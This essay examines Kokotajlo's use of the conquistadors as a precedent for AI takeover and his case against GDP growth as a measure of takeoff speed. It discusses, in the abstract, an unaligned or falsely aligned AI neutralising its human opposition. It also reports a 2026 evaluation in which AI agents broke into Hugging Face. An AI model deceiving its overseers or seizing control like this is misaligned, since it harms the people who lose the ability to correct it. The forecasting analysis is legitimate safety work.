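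The second prediction bears most directly on the dispute with Barnett. Kokotajlo reasoned that Cortés already ruled Mexico before the disease arrived, and that the rebellion began because his men massacred nobles at a festival while he was away, and might not have happened otherwise. This is a fair argument, but 10% is a low threshold. If Cortés would have won one time in five without smallpox and four times in five with it, the prediction would come true, and Barnett would still be right that disease made most of the difference. But a one-in-five chance would be enough for Kokotajlo's claim that small forces *occasionally* conquer large regions.

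The unclear result on diplomatic cunning is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo, because he had guessed that cunning was the conquerors' advantage besides equipment. He thought the Aztecs should have foreseen the kidnapping and ambushed Cortés on the causeways into the city, but he found it hard to say how unreasonable they had been at the time. The Incas did worse, letting Pizarro through their defences, walking unarmed into his ambush and continuing to obey their emperor after his capture. Kokotajlo thinks they would have avoided these mistakes if they had known what happened in Mexico. That is evidence that experience mattered, and he had always treated experience as the source of the conquerors' cunning.

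The exercise was more honest than most reading, but it has limits. One reader pointed out that the criteria were vague. Another objected that Prescott's book was too old to rely on, since he lacked much of the documentary evidence historians now have, and recommended Restall instead. Kokotajlo replied that the recommended books were arguably more tendentious than Prescott's, since Prescott was at least trying mainly to recount events.

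In response to Barnett and others, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. After reading what he called three giant history books, he withdrew it and declared his original claims correct. The books were Prescott's history, one on the Portuguese whose title he could not remember, and *1493*, which Barnett had cited for the opposite view. He should have kept the caveat, because Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war and Cortés found an empire full of resentful subjects. Kokotajlo had argued that the caveat does little to weaken his conclusion, since wars and unrest are common.

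### Whose conquest it was

Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, published by Oxford University Press for the five-hundredth anniversary of the city's fall, disputes the idea that Spaniards conquered Mexico in 1521. He points out that most of the attackers were indigenous subjects of the Aztecs. At the end of June 1521, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more, about a tenth of the company, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the attackers then went home. They returned in July, when the defenders had retreated to one district and the city was clearly going to fall. A Publishers Weekly review of Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, described the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

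This fits the picture of a conqueror who wins by gathering allies. But those allies left when Cortés seemed to be losing, and he could not make them stay. Restall also denies that the victory was astonishing. He traces that idea to the conquistadors, who wrote their accounts to promote themselves. If he is right, the conquistadors exaggerated part of what Kokotajlo set out to explain.

Restall also argues that the conquest lasted three decades, from 1517 to 1547. When the last emperor surrendered, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, two of the city-states that had fought against him, were in a position to take over the region, and a thousand Spaniards were very far from controlling it. Spanish campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years, and most of the fighters were still indigenous.

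A reader who shared this view told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards didn't conquer Mexico. Kokotajlo replied that in that case Alexander didn't conquer Persia either. He was willing to accept that most people did not come under Spanish control until much later, but said that for his purposes a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst takes another century to arrive. He imagined an American in 1492 who hears of strangers across the sea and wonders whether his people will have time to learn their tactics and unite against them.

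This is the point of no return again, and it answers the complaint about slow control well, but it doesn't establish when the chance to expel the Spaniards ended. August 1521 looks too early if two city-states were strong enough to take over the region. Kokotajlo also saw that he could be wrong for another reason, which is that perhaps too few people wanted to expel the Spaniards. Another reader noted that the Spaniards at first left local elites in place and took over the existing system of tribute and forced labour, and that they treated the Tlaxcalans better than others. For many people one empire had replaced another, and by the time they had a stronger reason to rebel, it was much harder.

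### Thousands of years behind

Kokotajlo's second premise was that the conquerors' technology was better "but not that much better". Devereaux, a military historian, disagrees in *Collections* (2021), an essay on his blog ACOUP about how a computer game treats the rise of Europe. He calls the outcome in the Americas "wildly overdetermined" because disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and disciplined formations would each probably have been enough. In his account, guns mattered less than any of these. Apart from the ships, these advantages were old, and a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army would have had many of them. He puts American armies "thousands of years behind" those of the Old World in military technology, though often not in other kinds.

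When a reader quoted this, Kokotajlo said he saw no strong conflict with his post and agreed that technology was the main factor. He had already argued in his talk that people exaggerate how good the Spaniards' equipment was. Many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the Spaniards were nearly annihilated several times. He learned from Prescott that the Aztecs never quite mastered pikes, which he thought could have done more than anything else to stop the Spaniards. He also learned that Cortés had brought a shipbuilder, who organised the building of a small fleet on the lake around the capital. Kokotajlo wondered whether Cortés could have won without the fleet.

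Devereaux asks how far behind the Native Americans were in technology, while Kokotajlo asks whether they could still kill a Spaniard. They could, so his claim that the Spaniards had no "god-like" technology holds, but "not that much better" is wrong for Mexico and Peru. People usually measure a lead in AI in months or years, as Kokotajlo does in his posts on soft takeoff, and a victory by armies with a lead of thousands of years is little evidence about whether three years would be enough. He can still argue that an AI might invent something as unfamiliar to us as cavalry was to the Aztecs, but then its technological advantage would no longer be modest.

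Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, come closer to Kokotajlo's conclusion. They call the fight in Mexico and Peru "deeply unequal", but they also write that even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies cut off from the rest of the world's technology, though not against others. They say Pizarro's 168 men and 67 horses could not have brought down the Mughal Empire in India, where soldiers had their own guns and steel swords. A slow takeoff would give people years to get used to weaker AI systems, which should put them in a position closer to the Mughals' than the Incas'.

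### Afonso's ports

Neither disease nor isolation had weakened Afonso's enemies, so much of the argument depends on his case. Kokotajlo thought the two sides' technology was "pretty similar", which was true on land but not at sea. Devereaux writes that no other ship in the Indian Ocean could beat a Portuguese warship, because of how people built ships there. The Portuguese could therefore control trade by making merchant ships carry a pass called the *cartaz*.

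The historian Roger Lee de Jesus reaches a similar view in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (2021). Some Asian ships had no iron nails, and few Asian states besides China had a navy, so the Portuguese were often fighting merchants. Afonso did much less well when he could not rely on his ships. He failed to take Aden in 1513, and de Jesus dates his conquest of Hormuz to 1515, while Kokotajlo has the plan complete by 1513. In 1512 his ships' guns could not break a fort near Goa, but he won there on land with trained formations of pikemen and gunners, a method that veterans had brought back from the wars in Italy.

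De Jesus also shows how much chroniclers could exaggerate the odds. Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about a hundred Portuguese held Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504, or 800 to one. He estimates that there were at most 5,000 attackers and about 130 Portuguese, or fewer than 40 to one, and the Portuguese also had the support of Cochin's small army.

The Portuguese advantage did not last. In 1522 a Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese with guns copied from theirs. By 1546 an official was complaining that the kingdoms around Cochin had more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannon. The next year a Portuguese governor with 1,800 men faced the sultan of Gujarat and about 5,000 soldiers, but turned back when he realised that the sultan was drawing him away from his boats.

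Sharman generalises from cases like these in *Empires of the Weak*, arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. According to the publisher's summary at Boffins Books, he explains their expansion by their deference to strong Asian and African states, disease in the Americas and supremacy at sea. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, also stresses local allies. On this view, the Portuguese kept their ports partly because the great land powers did not much mind. Barnett objected more simply that Afonso took trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo asked what difference that made, since Afonso had far fewer men than his enemies and Malacca was itself a city-state.

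Kokotajlo wants to show that a small force can end up ruling a society, but Afonso's conquests mostly show that such a force can seize the trade between societies, most of whose rulers had no navies. They are good evidence that conquerors did not always need disease to succeed, but weaker evidence that cunning mattered, because nobody could match his ships.

### Three successes

Kokotajlo expected to be accused of cherry-picking his cases, and argued that three such conquerors from one small region and period cannot be a coincidence. He had not heard of Afonso when he began the post, but predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching.

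That search could find successes but could not show how often expeditions failed. A reader at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, and Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If there were twelve, and each of the fifteen expeditions, including the three successes, had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of three or more successes would be about 18%. It would be one in a thousand if only the three famous expeditions had set out. Kokotajlo can object that the twelve never found an empire to attack, and that the Spaniards conquered both of the big empires in the Americas. But the successes were not independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés. They probably did have a common cause, as Kokotajlo says, but we cannot tell from the pattern whether it was cunning, steel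 or ships.

The Maya are a better counterexample than the starving explorers. The reader who denied that there had been a conquest said that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture and were harder to subdue. Kidnapping an emperor works only if people keep obeying him. Kokotajlo accepted most of that reader's facts but not the conclusion. SuperSummary's guide to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* points out that people still call Maya resistance in Yucatán the "Great Maya Revolt", though "revolt" implies that the Spaniards were already in charge.

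Kokotajlo raised the case of Japan himself. When an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853 to force the country open, he thought the technological gap was no smaller than the one between Cortés and the Aztecs. But the Japanese had followed foreign affairs through Dutch and Chinese visitors to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned them that Perry was coming. Kokotajlo predicted that the emperor would have stayed well away from the negotiations. He then found that the emperor was a figurehead, but that the man in charge had kept his distance. He also wrote that Japan modernised without a change of regime. This is wrong, because the shogunate that dealt with Perry fell in 1868, though to other Japanese rather than to the Americans. He took Japan as a sign that knowing what to expect can make up for worse weapons, but suspected that Japanese unity, or a less rapacious invader, may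 have mattered more.

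## World GDP as a measure of timelines and takeoff speed

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the point of no return could easily come years before economic growth picks up. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect instead that transformative AI will first make output grow faster, and that everyone will see this in the statistics while there is still time to act.

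### From 3% to 100% a year

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Forecasters define AI milestones by much higher growth rates. Ajeya Cotra, who studied timelines at Open Philanthropy, thinks of transformative AI as software that would make growth ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Others use the first year in which world GDP doubles, which Kokotajlo considers a much worse definition. Paul Christiano uses growth to define takeoff speed. In his wording, which appears in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling.

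| Growth per year | Doubling time | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the present rate |
| 9% | 8 years | What Kokotajlo would call a noticeable acceleration |
| 19% | 4 years | The average over Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Cotra's transformative AI |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's one-year doubling |

By Christiano's standard, a fast takeoff would be almost unprecedented. The AI Impacts page, for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, looks for times when world output doubled within some period but had never before doubled within a period four times as long. There are only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. In the clearer case, output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.

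Whether AI would break the pattern depends on how fast its output grows. A reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, human output is 1, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total roughly doubled from 1 to 2. Growth in human output takes it past a full doubling, so this is a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people, and the four years before it would look fairly ordinary.

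Kokotajlo also objects to forecasts that start from the growth figures. He admires David Roodman's model of world output over the last ten thousand years, whose median projection reaches infinity in 2047. Kokotajlo calculates that this implies transformative AI in 2037, but he doubts that Roodman would want anyone to use the model that way. Other people had told him that transformative AI is unlikely because growth has stagnated, or that it must be more than five years away because AI is not yet adding to growth. In one version of the argument, anyone who gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should have given nearly the same chance of 8% growth by 2025.

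### Two effects of better AI

Kokotajlo argues that faster growth would be an effect of better AI, since he doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could cause it in the next twenty years. A point of no return due to AI would also be an effect of better AI. But the abilities that speed up an economy may differ from those that take away people's influence, and the two effects may follow better AI after different delays. He compares predicting AI from growth to predicting future fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

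Suppose that AI able to transform the economy arrives in 2030, but companies need five years to build the factories and robots, so growth picks up in 2035. Suppose also that an AI able to outmanoeuvre its opponents arrives in 2033 and needs six months to do so. The point of no return then comes before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI arrived first. If companies need only two years, growth picks up in 2032 and people get some warning.

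This is less of a problem for Cotra's definition than for Christiano's. Her definition is based on how AI *would* affect growth if people used it wherever it was profitable, so slow adoption doesn't change whether an AI qualifies. It can still exclude an AI that is good at politics and bad at most jobs.

Kokotajlo offers several ways in which the point of no return could come first. In one, AI is still expensive. It has to cost less than workers to automate their jobs, but a faction might happily pay a million dollars a day for one very good political adviser. That is $365 million a year, which is far too much to replace a clerk but modest if it buys control of a large country. In another, a cold war between superpowers keeps most of the best AI research off the market, so technology that could speed up growth is hoarded by its owners.

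He later added Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation might keep AI out of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes a similar complaint about regulation in housing and medicine, but adds that these rules would probably not stop people from using AI for safety research, so flat GDP growth could hide both danger and progress on safety.

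An unaligned AI might not need to take over a government. It wins if it can neutralise its opposition, which Kokotajlo described in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. If the method meant to make the AI safe has failed, the AI only has to support the important people who already believe the method worked. This has looked harder since the petition by AI company employees, though the AI would still have powerful people to agree with.

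These scenarios show that growth *may* come too late. When Kokotajlo reviewed the post, he said that the point of no return would probably come first. Listing ways this could happen doesn't show that it's probable, because he didn't make a similar list for the opposite order. For example, cheap, unambitious AI might automate office work years before any system could win a political fight. This objection doesn't affect his more modest claim that growth is only loosely connected to what matters. If all the important abilities arrive together, takeoff is fast and growth comes too late to be a warning, and if they arrive separately, they can arrive in either order.

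### Five features instead of a growth rate

Kokotajlo proposes to call takeoff slow to the extent that the period leading up to the first major potential point of no return has five features:

1. There are "warning shots", smaller failures of alignment that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
2. The AIs are varied, rather than adjusted copies of the same trained model.
3. Many more people are very worried about AI.
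4. Many projects share in the progress, instead of a few.
5. The world is strange and fast-moving, and new technology has upset people's strategic expectations.

He admits that this gives no precise test, but he would rather refine it than keep a precise definition that captures the wrong thing. A reader called Ofer suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with a transformative ability at a time when most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely to be built within a year. Kokotajlo liked this and wondered whether to combine it with warning shots and awareness of risk into a single measure of how surprised people are.

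Kokotajlo describes two futures in which his definition and Christiano's disagree. In one, products take years to spread. By the time anyone builds an AGI that only pretends to be aligned, weaker AI has made a lot of money, there have been many warning shots and everybody is alarmed. Takeoff is slow by his five features. But the AGI neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have reached most of the economy, and research then accelerates so much that growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's definition.

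In the other, a government joins a leading technology company, requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AGI. The AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours, so it replaces hardly anyone, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition. Growth then rises gradually, because the AGI is expensive and has to overcome various restrictions, and world GDP doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although a single project was in control and people had little chance to prepare.

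Both stories are coherent, but the five features have a practical disadvantage that Kokotajlo doesn't discuss. They describe a period that ends with a point of no return, and people living through it won't know when that point comes, whereas anyone can look up whether world GDP has doubled in the last four years. The features also measure how well prepared and how dispersed the world is more than how fast AI improves, so measuring speed requires another metric.

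### Europe in 1700

If a slow takeoff will resemble the Industrial Revolution, it matters what happened before growth accelerated the first time. Kokotajlo thinks non-Western peoples had already passed their point of no return by 1700, when European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports around Africa and Asia. World GDP still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and he thinks growth really picked up only around 1850.

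A reader replied on the EA Forum that growth was already remarkable by then, using population as a rough guide to output in a mostly agricultural world. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700. The world's rate doubled from 0.09% to 0.18%. Even 0.14% was high by earlier standards. If the world had sustained it from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have grown about 4,000-fold, but estimates of the real increase are closer to 50-fold.

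Kokotajlo answered with GDP figures in which growth reached 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. He said he had chosen 1700 because it was the first date when an observer would have noticed a change, and the point of no return had already passed. The reader offered a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and people agree that something new is happening only at the end of the 7 years. The reader would not find that surprising and wasn't sure the two of them disagreed. Kokotajlo concluded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return.

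Another weakness of the claim about 1700 is that Europeans then ruled neither China nor the Mughal Empire. It is hard to see why the people of those empires could no longer influence what would happen, especially if Sharman is right that Europe was not yet militarily superior. The peoples of Mexico and Peru are a much better precedent, because they lost control of their future long before growth accelerated anywhere.

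### Could growth come first?

Christiano read the post and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He told Kokotajlo that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, and that companies will be able to deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but didn't change his mind.

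Matthew Barnett, who had disagreed with Kokotajlo about the conquistadors, supported him here by quoting a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They argue that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer raised output in the long run but may have lowered it at first, because they required costly restructuring. Christiano could reply that AI, unlike a dynamo, could do much of the restructuring itself. But AI would already have to do most kinds of work well, so this argument is stronger for the later part of a takeoff than for the beginning.

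The dispute also affects timelines. Kokotajlo pointed out that if AGI arrives in 2030 after a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, the world economy should double between about 2025 and 2028 and start accelerating even earlier. He saw no sign of this. Cotra and Christiano took its absence mostly as evidence that AGI was more than ten years away, while Kokotajlo took it mostly as evidence that takeoff would not be slow in that sense.

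A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defended a smaller role for economic measures, as an upper bound on the advantage an AI would need to take over. The commenter argued that an AI controlling more than half of world GDP could probably take over by military force, without unproven powers of persuasion. Kokotajlo replied that it would be better to list the skills that could bring on a point of no return and find a measure for each.

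The bound is valid but loose. If human output stays constant and an AI controls everything added to it, the AI's share reaches half when world GDP has doubled, which takes 2.6 years at 30% annual growth. Cortés started far below that level, so a government that waits until the bound is reached may wait far too long.

### Measures since 2020

Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy considers measuring takeoff by the years it takes GDP growth to rise from 5% to 30%. Davidson prefers another measure because bottlenecks could limit or delay AI's effect on GDP even if AI improved explosively. He counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they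 made it a priority.

His best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithm quality. In his simulations, the median time to get there is about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The measure removes the delay in adoption but keeps the economic weights. The report acknowledges that the model can't predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception, which are among the abilities Kokotajlo worries about most.

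*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, tracks the speed of AI research. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the scenario, AI makes research at the leading company 50% faster in 2026, and in late 2027 the company makes a year's progress in a week. Research speed is closer than GDP to what he wants to know, since faster research is one of the things that could bring on a point of no return, but it is harder for outsiders to observe. The inputs to research are somewhat easier to follow. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rates growth in computing power as mostly on pace, except possibly for the size of the largest training run.

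Capability indices measure AI systems directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain is about four months of progress. Such an index can show that AI is speeding up, but nobody knows which score would be enough for a takeover.

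### Growth and AI in 2026

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Kokotajlo has conceded that growth in the most technologically advanced countries is a better indicator than world growth, but the forecast for the United States is lower, at 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If the world economy grows by 3.4% in 2027, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years to double in the four years from January 2027.

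AI does affect these figures. The IMF raised its 2026 forecast slightly, largely because of investment in AI infrastructure, which is helping to offset an energy shock from the war in the Middle East. But building data centres and chips would raise GDP for a while even if the AI turned out to be useless.

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 35% faster. The actual speedup could be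 higher, because AI also helps people with the rest.

AI can now do some things that the best mathematicians could not, yet world economic growth is slightly lower than last year. Someone who thought AGI by 2032 was plausible only if growth reached 8% by 2025 would have been badly misled about how fast AI was improving. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that growth lags behind capability, though part of the explanation may be that proving theorems and running an economy take different abilities. It doesn't show that a point of no return comes before growth accelerates, because growth has not accelerated yet and nobody has established that people have lost most of their influence over AI.

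The evidence for the five features in 2026 is mixed, and the judgements here are not Kokotajlo's. There has been at least one warning shot. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and the evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Concern about AI has spread far beyond a few bloggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely, but three leading companies are not many, and each runs huge numbers of copies of a few models. There has been upheaval in mathematics, while most of the economy looks fairly normal. On balance, this is closer to Kokotajlo's slow takeoff than to his fast one, if 2026 belongs to the period he has in mind.

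### What he foresaw for 2026

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo imagined that by 2026 AI assistants would finally work for serious economic tasks. There would be a stock market boom and a new chip shortage, and hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots. The new products would not yet have accelerated world GDP growth, just as the internet had not. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to have divided the internet into separate ideological territories.

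In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the forecast with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo counted his predictions about assistants and flat growth as successes, but said he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots and overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He thought he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he considered its real effect very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected.

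An outside reader had already graded 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), marking 19 as fully right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Technical predictions did better than social ones. That is a good record for a story that Kokotajlo never expected to come true in detail, but it mostly concerns technology, and his argument about the point of no return depends at least as much on politics.

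Kokotajlo's correct GDP forecast is not much evidence for his theory, since almost anyone in 2021 would have predicted ordinary growth for 2026. His expectations for the years after that were more unusual. He never published the 2027 instalment, but he later revealed that AI takes over that year in his unfinished draft. He suspected that readers who thought AGI was at least twenty years away had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. He doesn't deny that growth will eventually be enormous. He told Collier that economists who rule out growth above 10% a year are treating an unfamiliar idea as an impossible one, and pointed out that rabbits and grass can reproduce in weeks.
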